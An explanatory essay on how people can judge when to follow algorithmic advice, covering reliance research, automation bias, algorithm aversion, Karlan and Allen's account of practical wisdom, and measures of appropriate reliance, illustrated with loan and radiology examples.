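# What people need in order to decide well with algorithmic advice

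## What it means to decide with algorithmic advice

Algorithmic advice is a prediction, classification or recommendation that a computer system gives to a person who makes the final decision. For example, doctors receive it about scans, recruiters about job candidates, and bank staff about borrowers. Psychologists, computer scientists and philosophers have found that people often follow such advice when it is wrong and reject it when it is right. Karlan and Allen (2022), in *Engineered wisdom for learning machines*, attribute good use of this advice to practical wisdom, by which they mean, roughly, broad knowledge combined with an awareness of limits.

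One of their examples is a loan decision, expanded here with some invented detail. A woman who owns a bakery asks her bank for money to buy a second oven. The bank has fitted a statistical system to the records of its past borrowers, and the system puts her chance of default at 18 per cent. The bank lends only below 10 per cent, so the loan officer's screen shows a recommendation to reject. The officer also knows that the woman's income fell last year because a flood closed the shop for two months, a fact missing from the system's data.

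Whether he should follow the recommendation depends first on how likely the system is to be right about this applicant, which may differ a good deal from its average accuracy. The data include the fall in income but not the flood, and among past borrowers a fall of that size may usually have meant a failing business. In Karlan and Allen's version, the fault may be worse, because the applicant belongs to a minority group and the system may have rejected her on objectionable grounds. They add that a complex network can be so opaque that the officer cannot find out whether race entered the calculation. Their practically wise officer would take a second look at the application.

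The officer's own judgement needs the same scrutiny. He knows about the flood, but he has also met the applicant and liked her, and he may be giving a good story more weight than it deserves. A record of how often his past judgements were right would help, but he doesn't have one, because the bank never learns whether the applicants he turned away would have repaid.

An estimate of default does not settle every question the officer faces. The 18 per cent is a prediction, while the 10 per cent limit is the bank's policy, and he can accept the prediction and still think the limit is wrong for a sound business with flood insurance. He must follow anti-discrimination law whatever the estimate is. Calling the insurer would take twenty minutes, which he does not have for every file.

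Reliance is acting on the advice, whatever the officer feels about the system that produced it. Over-reliance is following a recommendation that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting one that is right. An override is any decision that departs from the recommendation, and it can be good or bad. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of experiments on AI-assisted decisions, uses "appropriate reliance" only for telling right advice from wrong and acting accordingly. The hope is for complementarity, meaning that the officer and the system together do better than either would alone.

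### Advice, automation and delegation

*Advice from artificial intelligence* (2024), a review in organisational psychology, defines advice as communication about a future action that is meant, or appears to be meant, to guide the person who will take it. A system that advises leaves the action to that person. If the bank let the system reject applicants by itself, that would be full automation, and the officer would have nothing to decide. In medicine, the clinician remains the final decision maker in most deployments, according to *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026).

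Some systems fall in between and act unless a person steps in. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 worked this way. Karlan and Allen recount that the car's software never classified the woman crossing the road with her bicycle as a pedestrian. The employee in the driver's seat could have taken control, but the car had been driving well and she had mostly been looking at her phone. The car gave the employee no recommendation to consider, and she had only a moment to notice that something was wrong.

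Delegating differs from taking advice because the person hands over a case before seeing the system's answer. The loan officer might, for example, leave all loans under $5,000 to the system and read none of the files. He needs a sound view of how he and the system compare over the whole batch to delegate well, whereas taking advice well means judging one answer against one file, and he can use anything he notices in either. This distinction matters when reading the evidence because the best-known experiments on people's resistance to algorithms tested delegation.

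### What different systems show the user

The bakery's 18 per cent is a risk score, a single number that the system computes from a fixed list of inputs. The user has to supply everything else, including facts outside the list and a view of how much risk is acceptable. Mistakes are hard to see because nothing in a score shows whether it is right. A single outcome doesn't show this either, since about 82 of every hundred borrowers with a true risk of 18 per cent will repay. People can tell that the scores are too high, or too high for some group, only by comparing them with outcomes over many cases.

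An image classifier labels a picture, often with a confidence figure, and the user can usually see the picture too. A radiologist who can read the scan herself therefore has a check that the loan officer lacks. But classifiers can fail on pictures that people find easy. Karlan and Allen describe how a change too small for the eye to detect can lead a network to confidently label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon. Anyone can catch that error, but a similar error about a faint shadow on a lung would look like an ordinary disagreement between two readers, and the classifier's high confidence would count against the radiologist's reading.

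With a conversational language model such as ChatGPT, the answer depends on the question and on which facts the user thought to type in. An officer who describes the fall in the bakery's income but omits the flood gets an answer that doesn't take the flood into account. The model answers in prose, usually with reasons, and the error may be one false sentence among several true ones. If he asks for a justification, it comes from the same model, so it is not an independent check. In 2022 Karlan and Allen could still point to a decline in quality as the requested text grew longer, which gave the reader some warning, but current models stay fluent at far greater length. People also use chat systems simply to search and explore. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) separates this use from advice, since the system is then a tool for finding information rather than an adviser on a decision.

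### The judge-adviser experiment

To measure how much advice changes people's decisions, an experimenter has to know what they would have decided without it. If the officer rejects the bakery after reading "reject", he may have followed the system or meant to reject all along. In a judge-adviser experiment, the participant, who plays the judge, therefore gives one estimate before seeing the advice and a final estimate afterward. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) used this design for several tasks, including guessing a man's weight from a photograph.

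The usual measure is weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone first guesses 143 pounds, sees advice of 163 and settles on 152. They have moved 9 of the 20 pounds between their first guess and the advice, so their weight on advice is 9/20, or 0.45. The weight is 0 if they ignore the advice and 1 if they adopt it, and it is undefined if their first guess already equals the advice. When the adviser is one other person picked at random, averaging the two guesses is generally the most accurate policy, which gives a weight of 0.5. Logg and colleagues report that people typically move only 30 to 35 per cent of the way to the advice.

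Giving advice a high weight can lead to a better answer or a worse one. In another of their experiments, participants received a forecast of 20 per cent that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, and one of 12 per cent that a North American or EU government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack by the end of that year. Tesla fell short, and the sanctions came on 29 December. A participant who began at 50 per cent on both questions and adopted both forecasts would have given the advice a weight of 1 each time. His Brier score, which measures forecasting error from 0 to 2, would have improved from 0.5 to 0.08 on Tesla and worsened from 0.5 to 1.55 on the sanctions. The outcome doesn't show that 12 per cent was a foolish estimate, since unlikely things do happen. The loan officer has the same difficulty with his 18 per cent.

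### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a computer's output over contrary evidence from elsewhere. Much of the early work on it came from aviation. In one experiment, researchers gave pilots a false automated alert with an instruction to shut down an engine. Every pilot who received the alert shut the engine down, although the same pilots insisted in an interview that they would only reduce the power to idle. People can also err by omission, when they miss a problem because the computer raised no alarm.

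Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found the opposite tendency. In the first of their five studies, 361 people forecast how well MBA students had done, using data from the students' applications. Some first saw a statistical model make fifteen forecasts, with the true result after each. Others saw their own results, or both, or neither. All of them then chose whether their pay for ten more students would depend on the model's forecasts or their own. The model was more accurate, with an average error of about 22 percentile points against 27 for the participants. Yet people who had seen it perform chose it less often than people who had not, even when they had seen it outperform them. Confidence in the model averaged 3.0 on a five-point scale among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.5 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing their own larger errors did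 not reliably change people's confidence in themselves.

Algorithm aversion, in its original sense, is a loss of confidence in an algorithm after seeing it err. The participants decided whether to delegate to the model before they saw any of the ten forecasts that would count. The result therefore doesn't show how much weight they would have given the model's forecast for a particular student if they had seen it before deciding.

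Logg and colleagues did measure weight on advice. All 202 participants in their photograph task saw the same advice, 163 pounds, which was the average of earlier participants' guesses and one pound below the true answer. Participants gave the advice an average weight of 0.45 when the experimenters attributed it to an algorithm and 0.30 when they attributed it to other people, a result the researchers named algorithm appreciation. This finding and Dietvorst's are more compatible than their names suggest, because Logg's participants had seen no errors, and Dietvorst's participants who had also seen none preferred the model or were indifferent.

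People can appreciate algorithms and still give them too little weight. In a follow-up experiment, Logg and colleagues told participants that the algorithm drew on 314 people's estimates. Participants gave its advice a weight of 0.34, though Logg and colleagues judged that they should have dropped their own guess altogether. Seventy national security professionals discounted advice from every source more heavily than lay people did, and were less accurate than lay people when the advice came from an algorithm. A loan officer with twenty years' experience may be more like these professionals than like the volunteers in an online panel.

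More recent syntheses suggest that whether people favour algorithms depends on the circumstances. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, covers more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. According to MIT Sloan, people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and the task does not call for personal treatment, as in forecasting a product's sales. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 effects from two decades of consumer experiments and found a slight aversion on average, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The aversion varied with the domain and with the label researchers gave the AI.

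### Why the amount of trust is the wrong target

Firms that sell algorithmic advice worry about aversion, and people who investigate accidents worry about automation bias. Both concerns raise the question of whether users should trust these systems more or less, but trust is an attitude, while reliance is what people do. Raees and Papangelis point out that the two do not always match. One user may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with her, and another may distrust it but have to rely on it anyway. A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot show whether either user follows the right advice.

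Warning people about over-reliance can also make their decisions worse, as an invented example shows. Suppose the bank's system is right about 90 applicants in 100, and the officer alone would be right about 80. If he trusts the system completely, he makes 10 mistakes, all from over-reliance. If the bank then warns him about automation bias, he may grow suspicious and override 20 recommendations, choosing them no better than at random. On average he corrects 2 bad recommendations but overturns 18 good ones, and ends with 26 mistakes. Suppose instead that he overrides only 10, of which 8 are in fact wrong. He then makes 4 mistakes, the 2 bad recommendations he missed and the 2 good ones he overturned, which is fewer than he or the system would make alone. He relies on the system only slightly less than if he trusted it completely, so the gain comes almost entirely from which cases he chose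 to override.

People sometimes decide better if they rely more, or less, on a system in every case. They should rely more on a system that is much better than they are when they have little to add, as with the average of 314 guesses, and less on one that is worse than they are. But such a lesson applies only to one system on one kind of task. The officer could not use it to judge whether a flood makes this recommendation a bad one.

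## Practical wisdom as an account of what users need

Karlan and Allen want users to aim for practical wisdom, whereas firms and accident investigators have mostly argued about how much to trust a system. Many philosophers have described wisdom as something hardly anyone attains, so Karlan and Allen set out to define a version that bank staff or radiologists could reach with enough training, but still demanding enough to keep them out of trouble.

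### Wisdom, knowledge, understanding and skill

They start with people who have knowledge, understanding or skill but are not wise. One is the professor who knows his own field thoroughly and gives opinions, often poor ones, on other people's. Someone can also lack wisdom within a single subject, like the trivia champion who knows a great deal about one war but has nothing useful to say about it or about war in general. Their example of understanding without wisdom is Aristophanes' Socrates, an intellectual who is absorbed in trivial questions and looks down on how others live. Their last case is a very skilful tennis player who has no insight into how she plays and may be unable to teach her skill.

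These people lack breadth of knowledge and metacognition, which means monitoring and regulating one's own thinking. The professor lacks breadth outside his field, and the trivia champion lacks it inside hers. The professor also doesn't notice where his competence ends, and the tennis player doesn't know what hers consists of. On Karlan and Allen's account, a wise person also recognises what kind of situation she is in and picks a way of deciding that suits it, which they call strategy selection.

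The tennis player is the least convincing case. She may adjust perfectly to the wind and to her opponent, and that looks like awareness of limits even if she can't describe it. Karlan and Allen cite research in which highly skilled people often had less insight into their skill than more reflective people of lower rank. This shows that greater skill doesn't always bring greater insight, but good decisions might still depend mostly on the skill. Swartwood (2013), in *Wisdom as an expert skill*, argues that wisdom is an expert skill with a large intuitive part as well as a reflective one. On his view, a radiologist who rightly distrusts a certain kind of output but can't say why would already have some of what wisdom requires.

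### A concept built for a purpose

Karlan and Allen use conceptual engineering, in which philosophers shape a concept to serve a particular purpose instead of analysing what people already mean by a word. They don't claim to have found the essence of wisdom, so a counterexample weakens their account less than it would a traditional definition. If someone points to a wise old farmer who knows little beyond his farm, Karlan and Allen can reply that they were not trying to capture every use of "wise". A critic has to show that the concept serves its purpose badly, or that another would serve it better.

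They define practical wisdom as a "suite of knowledge, understanding, and skill" that a person uses to find out the truth about a domain and to make better decisions in it. The definition gives prominence to two components:

1. the breadth of understanding, knowledge and skill that good judgements need;
2. the metacognitive awareness that a person needs to form a rational strategy for handling her own limits and those of her environment.

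For the loan officer, breadth would include knowing that a bakery that closed for two months differs from one that is losing customers, and that the system has no data on floods. Metacognition would include noticing that he liked the applicant and that he has no record of how such hunches turned out. Allen described wisdom more briefly to Pittwire, the University of Pittsburgh's news site, as "the interaction between what you know and what you don't know".

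Karlan and Allen say they took breadth from philosophy and metacognition from psychology, because philosophers who treat wisdom as an ideal have had little reason to dwell on human limits. But metacognition also has a precedent in ancient philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wisdom in Contemporary Analytic Philosophy* describes a reading of Plato's *Apology* on which Socrates' wisdom is a kind of humility.

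### Aristotle and the place of ethics

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes a person of practical wisdom as someone who can deliberate well about what is good for them, considering the good life in general and not only health or strength. He lists practical wisdom separately from philosophic wisdom, now usually called theoretical wisdom, among five states by which the soul reaches truth. Theoretical wisdom concerns things that cannot be otherwise, such as first principles, while practical wisdom concerns what people can change by acting, since nobody deliberates about things they cannot affect.

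Karlan and Allen accept this distinction but doubt that it matters much in practice. They are sceptical that unchanging first principles exist, and they expect a user to need both theoretical knowledge and practical skill. The loan officer has to know something about how statistical models go wrong and act sensibly on that knowledge while other files wait.

In the Aristotelian tradition, practical wisdom also requires ethical virtue, because deciding wisely depends on having the right goals. *Can We Measure Practical Wisdom?* (Swartwood, 2020) explains that Aristotle called skill in working out how to get whatever one wants "cleverness", and reserved practical wisdom for people who direct that skill at the right goals, at the right times and for the right reasons. On this view, a swindler who plans well is clever, but he cannot become wise by planning better because his goals are wrong.

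Karlan and Allen do not say whether wisdom requires virtue, because philosophers and psychologists disagree about it. *The Science of Wisdom in a Polarized World* (2020), a consensus statement by Igor Grossmann and other psychologists, identifies wisdom with the "morally-grounded application of metacognition to reasoning and problem-solving". In *The Missing Links* (2020), Sternberg found this model useful but thought it lacked four crucial elements. Karlan and Allen cite the exchange as a sign that the role of morality is unsettled. They hold, however, that moral reasons are part of what makes a decision good, and that people who use powerful systems must learn about the ethical issues. They leave open whether this calls for the full set of virtues or only a thinner notion of better and worse decisions.

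An account of what users need probably cannot stay neutral about whose interests count when a decision affects someone else. Suppose a loan officer is considering a bakery with an estimated default risk of 18 per cent. If a repaid loan earns the bank $1,000 and a default costs it $9,000, the bank breaks even at a risk of 10 per cent and should turn the bakery down. But a sound borrower also loses something when the bank refuses her. If she loses $1,000 and the officer counts it, approving the loan has an expected benefit of $1,640 (82 per cent of $2,000) against an expected loss of $1,620. The loan now just passes, leaving aside what a default would cost the borrower. Broader knowledge and better self-monitoring could make the 18 per cent estimate more accurate, but they would not settle whether the officer should count the applicant's $1,000.

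Karlan and Allen's own examples rely on moral judgments. They write that a kidnapper who picks his next victim with an unbiased face classifier is not using it safely. This kidnapper could have both components of practical wisdom, plenty of knowledge and a keen sense of his own limits, so the objection to him must rest on something else. Karlan and Allen can still be neutral about whether a wise person must have a good character and want to do what is right, which philosophers dispute, but not about which outcomes make a decision better. A bank that trains its officers in practical wisdom will have to decide whose losses count when it grades their answers.

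### An ideal or a set of components

Many philosophical accounts treat wisdom as a regulative ideal, which people can try to approximate but nobody reaches. Karlan and Allen prefer a "component-first" account, common among psychologists, in which wisdom is just a set of capacities that people have to different degrees. Psychology has been moving further in this direction. In *Navigating the Unknown*, Grossmann and Weststrate describe a shift in research from rare exemplars of wisdom to the processes that support sound judgement under uncertainty.

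Swartwood objects that nobody can measure a high achievement, or its components, without a clear standard of success. Chess has such a standard in Elo ratings, which are based on tournament results and let researchers check which abilities go with strength. Skill at picking the best move in a given position correlates well with players' rankings, while performance on memory tasks correlates weakly at best. Teaching has a cruder standard in students' test results. In a study that randomly assigned students to more than 3,000 American teachers, a measure combining several kinds of evidence predicted how much the students would achieve on tests. When raters scored videos of the teachers only on general good practice, such as giving good feedback, the scores did not correlate significantly with students' gains.

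Swartwood then imagines Mess, a game played with a chess set and won by the player whose strategy is more coherent and beautiful. People disagree widely about which Mess strategies are better, so nobody could say what makes a good player. He thinks living well presents a similar problem, because no set of rules captures what a person ought to do, all things considered, in every situation.

Swartwood concludes that the existing tests of wisdom don't measure it. In one, the Berlin Wisdom Paradigm, people think aloud about a problem, such as a 15-year-old girl who wants to get married right away, and trained raters score what they say. A highly rated answer pointed out that the girl might be terminally ill, have just lost her parents, or live in another culture. Swartwood argues that a clever undergraduate who had studied anthropology could say all this with no idea of what a particular girl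 should do. Tests of humility and open-mindedness have the same weakness, because a villain could do well on both. These traits may be necessary for wisdom, but they aren't enough, just as knowing the rules of chess isn't enough to play it well. Glück, a psychologist who has studied wisdom for over twenty years, says she can give an answer to a life problem that would probably score as wise, yet in family conflicts and useless meetings she sometimes yells and slams doors, or wants to.

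Karlan and Allen reply that the objection doesn't apply to a component-first account, because if wisdom is just its components, researchers can measure each one without first defining success for wisdom as a whole. They are right that a psychologist can measure whether a person's confidence matches her accuracy without a theory of wisdom. But their own definition refers to making better decisions, and a good score on a component doesn't show that a person makes them. Researchers still have to compare the scores with the decisions, as Swartwood asked.

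Swartwood's pessimism about finding a standard applies only partly to algorithmic advice. Many of these decisions rest on a prediction that later turns out right or wrong, as when a biopsy settles whether a shadow was a tumour. Researchers can then check whether people with a given capacity override the system at the right times. They cannot do this for applicants a bank rejects, or where the disagreement is about values. Swartwood discusses one method that needs no outcomes, the CWS ratio, which compares how much a person's judgments differ between different cases with how much they vary between similar ones. He rejects it as a solution, and lending shows one reason to doubt it, since a loan officer who consistently sorted applicants by race could score very well.

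Psychologists are still developing tests of practical wisdom. The Jubilee Centre's *Phronesis*, named after Aristotle's word for it, explains that the Centre's original test took over 45 minutes to complete and was complicated to score, so its researchers made a shorter one. A more convenient test doesn't answer Swartwood, who would want to know whether people with higher scores make better decisions.

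### Breadth as a part of wisdom or a precondition

The Toronto statement (Grossmann et al.) accepts that wisdom requires a minimum of intelligence but denies that a higher IQ is enough to produce more wisdom. Karlan and Allen read it as treating breadth of knowledge as a precondition. On their reading, a person needs a certain breadth of knowledge to be wise at all, and beyond that point wisdom consists of metacognition. If this is right, a competent loan officer who learns about flood insurance may make better decisions but does not become wiser. He does become wiser if breadth is part of wisdom itself.

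*Intelligence and wisdom* (2022), a study of 318 people between 15 and 70, reports a "triangular" relationship in which intelligence is necessary but not sufficient for wisdom. People with low intelligence scores don't reach high wisdom scores, while people with high intelligence scores may or may not. This pattern fits the precondition view, but it would also appear if intelligence were a necessary part of wisdom. Flour, for example, is necessary but not sufficient for bread, and is part of it. The researchers scored wisdom with the Berlin paradigm, two of whose five criteria are rich factual and rich procedural knowledge about life, so knowledge was already part of what they counted as wisdom.

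Karlan and Allen concede that the answer affects how to measure wisdom. They accept that tests of crystallised intelligence, meaning accumulated facts and vocabulary, measure breadth imperfectly, and that metacognition needs its own tests. For their purposes, they think little else depends on the answer, since both sides agree that a person can gain knowledge without gaining wisdom, as the example of the professor shows. They keep breadth as a component partly because philosophers have long regarded wisdom as a complex kind of knowledge, and partly because a lack of breadth causes many AI systems to fail.

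The choice has another consequence that Karlan and Allen don't discuss. According to *A Common Model is Essential for a Cumulative Science of Wisdom*, the psychologists' model also has two components, metacognition and moral aspirations. Morality therefore takes the place that breadth has in Karlan and Allen's model. This lets the psychologists deny that the kidnapper is wise without adding to their definition. But their model by itself gives a bank no reason to teach its officers more about floods, insurance or statistical models once they know the minimum.

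### General wisdom or wisdom in one domain

Both sides of this dispute can quote Aristotle. He says that a person with practical wisdom deliberates about the good life in general, but adds that people also credit someone with practical wisdom "in some particular respect" when he has calculated well towards a good end. Karlan and Allen follow the second usage, allowing that someone could be wise about tennis and nothing else, or wiser with her forehand than with her backhand. This makes their proposal more realistic for employers, since a bank can train its officers to judge small-business loans but is unlikely to make them wise about life.

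Decisions often involve more than one domain, which is a problem for a purely domain-bound account. Swartwood describes a parent who finds out that their spouse has arranged for someone to inflate their child's college admissions score. A lawyer could tell the parent how to stay out of legal trouble, but the parent would still have to weigh the child's interests, loyalty to the spouse and fairness to others, and no specialist covers all of that. The bakery loan is somewhat similar, because the officer's decision affects a woman's livelihood as well as the bank's losses. The professor's case is also a problem for this account. He overlooks that he has left his domain, so the awareness he needs has to work outside it.

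Evidence from psychology suggests that a person's wisdom varies a good deal from one situation to another. *Wisdom is a social-ecological rather than person-centric phenomenon* (Grossmann, Dorfman and Oakes, 2020) notes that people are more inclined to reason wisely about social challenges than about personal ones, although they know more about the personal ones. *Wisdom in time* (Grossmann, Smith and colleagues) reports that intellectual humility, open-mindedness and perspective-taking differ with the context. Much research has assumed that wisdom is a single trait that people show consistently, but *Wisdom Reconsidered* (Smith, Dorfman and colleagues) points out that this assumption had gone largely untested. This work concerns how people reason about their lives, so it bears only indirectly on computer advice. Still, a bank should not assume that an officer who judges one system's advice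 well will do the same with the next system it buys.

### Whether a wise user can tell that the algorithm is wrong

Karlan and Allen make a strong claim for practical wisdom. They write that a wise decision-maker, who knows which situations tend to make neural networks fail, will recognise when an adversarial example is causing the algorithm to err and discount the output. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that the system gets it wrong, like the panda photograph that the network labels a gibbon.

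A user catches this error by looking at the picture herself, which gives her a second source of evidence that the alteration did not affect. Knowing about adversarial examples may help her explain the error, but it does not help her spot it, because the altered photograph looks exactly like the original.

A short calculation shows how much depends on that second source. Let *e* be the system's error rate on a certain kind of case and *u* the user's error rate when she judges alone. Assume that the question has two possible answers and that the errors of the two are unrelated. When they disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, and the chance that it is the system is:

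*e*(1 − *u*) ÷ [*e*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *e*)*u*]

The error rates in this table are invented.

| Case | System's error rate | User's error rate | Chance that the system is wrong, if they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photograph of a panda | 2% | 0.1% | 95% |
| Faint shadow on a lung | 2% | 10% | 16% |
| A case on which the user can only guess | 2% | 50% | 2% |
| Faint shadow, scan from an old machine | 30% | 10% | 79% |

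With the panda, the user should trust what she sees. With the faint shadow, she should usually suspect that she is wrong. If she can only guess, she learns nothing from the disagreement, because the chance of a system error is still 2 per cent. Under these assumptions, the system is more likely than the user to be wrong only when its error rate is higher than hers.

The last row best supports Karlan and Allen's view. The radiologist reads shadows no better than before, but she knows that the system does badly on scans from the old machine, and that is enough to reverse her decision. Similarly, the loan officer can tell which rejected file to reopen because he knows that the system may discriminate, but he needs other evidence, such as a call to the insurer, to decide what to do with it.

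A subtle alteration to a hard scan defeats both methods. The system may be almost certain to get that scan wrong, but the scan looks like any other, so the radiologist will still assume an error rate of 2 per cent and will probably defer. Karlan and Allen mention fast-moving financial markets as a setting where people can only decide with an algorithm's help. A trader there can't pick out individual bad recommendations, but she can recognise this about herself and limit how much she stakes on any one recommendation. Such a policy fits their definition, since it is a rational strategy for handling limits. But relying on it means giving up the claim that a wise user will recognise the error, and the trader will sometimes lose money on advice she couldn't have known was bad.

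### Whether "wisdom" explains good decisions

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations with Twitter users, and withdrew it within a day because it was posting racist and sexist messages. Karlan and Allen call this a failure of practical wisdom by the designers. They suggest that the designers may have lacked breadth, if they didn't know what users would send, or metacognitive awareness, if they knew but didn't think through how it would affect Tay. Either could be true, but it seems that almost any blunder could be attributed afterwards to one or the other, so the diagnosis is less informative than it looks.

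On a component-first account, the word "wisdom" explains nothing that the components don't, but it is useful for bringing them together. Karlan and Allen accept that other frameworks might lead to similar recommendations, but claim that theirs offers a unified set of capacities from which the recommendations follow. They describe their arguments as a proof of concept, and the paper contains no experiment. According to the Templeton World Charity Foundation, which funded the project, one of the project's aims is to assess, with Ball State University, whether designing human-machine interactions around practical wisdom is effective.

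To find out whether the components explain anything, researchers would have to measure them before the decisions and separately from them. They could test radiologists on their knowledge of a system's weak spots, and on how well their confidence separates their right readings from their wrong ones, and then give them advice that is sometimes wrong. If radiologists with higher scores on the two tests were better at telling good advice from bad than others who read scans equally well on their own, breadth and metacognition would explain some of the difference. If only unaided accuracy mattered, a "wise" user of the system would simply be a good reader of scans. The first three rows of the table show why this is a serious possibility, since only the user's own error rate changes between them.

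## When to follow, check or overrule a recommendation

Suppose a radiologist and an image classifier label the same 100 scans only as "tumour" or "no tumour", and later tests show which label was correct for every scan. The numbers are invented.

| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Radiologist right** | 60 | 10 |
| **Radiologist wrong** | 20 | 10 |

The radiologist scores 70 alone, and the system scores 80. If she picked the right answer whenever either of them had it, she would score 90. They disagree on 30 scans, and the system is right about 20 of them. So she has to choose correctly on more than 20 of those 30 to do better than by following the system.

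She can't reach that score by compromising. If she tosses a coin over each disagreement, she can expect to get 15 right and score 75. If she follows the system in 27 disagreements picked at random and trusts herself in the other three, she can expect to score 79. As long as her choices are unrelated to who is right, her expected score is 70 + 10*p*, where *p* is the share of disagreements in which she follows the system. She can expect to beat 80 only if she knows something about which disagreements she is right in.

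She does have reason to look harder at the scans where she and the system disagree. If she follows the system, she will be wrong on a third of those scans but on only a seventh of the scans where they agree. However, half of the system's 20 errors are on scans she also got wrong, and she can't find those by comparing its answers with her own.

### How overlapping errors limit the gain

The benefit of having two judges depends on how often they make the same mistakes. In every row of this table the radiologist still scores 70 and the system 80.

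| Scans both get wrong | Disagreements | Score with perfect selection | Correct choices needed to beat the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 | more than 30 of 50 (60%) |
| 6 (unrelated errors) | 38 | 94 | more than 24 of 38 (63%) |
| 10 (the example above) | 30 | 90 | more than 20 of 30 (67%) |
| 18 | 14 | 82 | more than 12 of 14 (86%) |

When the radiologist's errors overlap heavily with the system's, she has little to gain and needs to be very discerning to gain it. If she also made all 20 of the system's errors, she could not improve on it at all. Their errors are likely to overlap when both work from the same evidence, since a faint tumour is hard for either to detect. They overlap less when she has private information, meaning relevant facts that the system lacks.

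A hospital therefore can't tell from the two accuracy figures whether a human check on the system is worthwhile. It also needs to know how often the radiologist is right when the system is wrong.

### Measuring the choice between two answers

Many experiments report how often people followed right advice and how often they rejected wrong advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, object that these figures include cases in which the person would have given the same answer anyway. They ask for an answer before showing the advice, as in the judge-adviser experiment, and count only the cases where exactly one of the two was right:

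relative AI reliance = times the user switched to right advice ÷ times the user was wrong at first and the advice was right

relative self-reliance = times the user kept a right answer ÷ times the user was right at first and the advice was wrong

The radiologist's denominators are 20 and 10. If she switches in 16 of the 20 cases and keeps her answer in 6 of the 10, her relative AI reliance is 0.8, her relative self-reliance is 0.6, and she scores 82. If the two values were swapped, she would score 80, because the system is right in twice as many of these cases as she is. Averaging the two measures would hide this difference.

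Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 200 people, who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a simple text classifier. The classifier was 86 per cent accurate in general, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it was correct on half of them. Some participants saw only its answer, and others also saw the words that had influenced it highlighted. Relative AI reliance was higher with highlighting, at 38.9 per cent against 29.6, but the difference was of borderline statistical significance. Relative self-reliance hardly differed, at 69.5 per cent with highlighting and 71.9 without.

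Without highlighting, people switched to right advice 29.6 per cent of the time and to wrong advice 28.1 per cent of the time. Someone who changed her mind at random in 29 per cent of disagreements would produce almost the same figures, so Schemmer and colleagues seem too generous in taking the 71.9 per cent of cases where people rejected wrong advice as a sign that they could recognise it. With highlighting, people switched to right advice 38.9 per cent of the time and to wrong advice 30.5 per cent, so the highlighted words may have helped them discriminate a little. Neither group did significantly better with advice than without it.

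Researchers have not settled on one measure of appropriate reliance. Schemmer and colleagues reserve the term for cases where a user with advice performs better than either the user or the system alone, so a radiologist who scores 82 qualifies but one who scores 80 does not. Raees and Papangelis found 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance objectively, and grouped them by three views of what it is. Twenty of the 22 recruited novices, so there is little direct evidence about experts like the radiologist.

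### Why more agreement can look like better judgement

The next table compares four ways in which the radiologist could settle her 30 disagreements with the system.

| Policy | Disagreements in which she follows the system | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 15 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 75 |
| Follows at random, nine times in ten | 27 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 79 |
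| Always follows | 30 | 1 | 0 | 80 |
| Follows with some discernment | 20 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 82 |

Suppose she used to toss a coin to decide whether to follow the system, and a training day persuades her to follow it nine times in ten. Her score rises by four points because the system is more accurate than she is, but she is no better at telling right advice from wrong. The hospital may well conclude, mistakenly, that the course improved her judgement.

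*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) shows that the same thing can happen when people see the advice without first giving an answer of their own. Final accuracy is then the share of all recommendations that are right and accepted plus the share that are wrong and overridden. Suppose a system is right 70 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions. A person who accepts 70 per cent of its recommendations at random will be right 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), and one who accepts 90 per cent at random will be right 66 per cent of the time. An experimenter who looked only at accuracy would record an eight-point improvement, even though neither person distinguished right recommendations from wrong ones.

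The improvement is real and might satisfy a hospital that cares only about this year's results, but it lasts only as long as the system stays accurate. If the hospital buys a scanner that the system handles badly, a radiologist who has learned to agree with the system will accept its new errors.

In several experiments, explanations may have improved people's reliance on advice without helping them tell right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, without evidence that people had become better at making that distinction. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), relative AI reliance (how often people replaced their own wrong answer with the AI's right one) was higher when explanations contained examples than when they only listed influential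 features. But people who saw examples kept their own right answers less often than people who saw no explanation.

An overall agreement rate is especially uninformative because it includes the cases where user and system agreed from the start. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) therefore also reports a "switch fraction", the share of initial disagreements in which the user switches to the system's answer. The discerning radiologist agrees with the system on 90 of her 100 final answers, but switches in only 20 of the 30 cases where they initially disagreed.

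These measures have a practical drawback because they require people to answer before they see the recommendation. Schoeffer and colleagues note that many real users see the recommendation together with the case, and that people who answer first may cling to their answer. A hospital would have to change how its radiologists work to measure their relative self-reliance.

### Relying too often, or on the wrong cases

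Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, compare the user with an ideally rational person who has the same information. This person knows how often the user and the AI are each right on each recognisable kind of case, and chooses between them accordingly. This is a fairer standard than always choosing correctly, because nobody can always know which of two plausible answers will turn out right.

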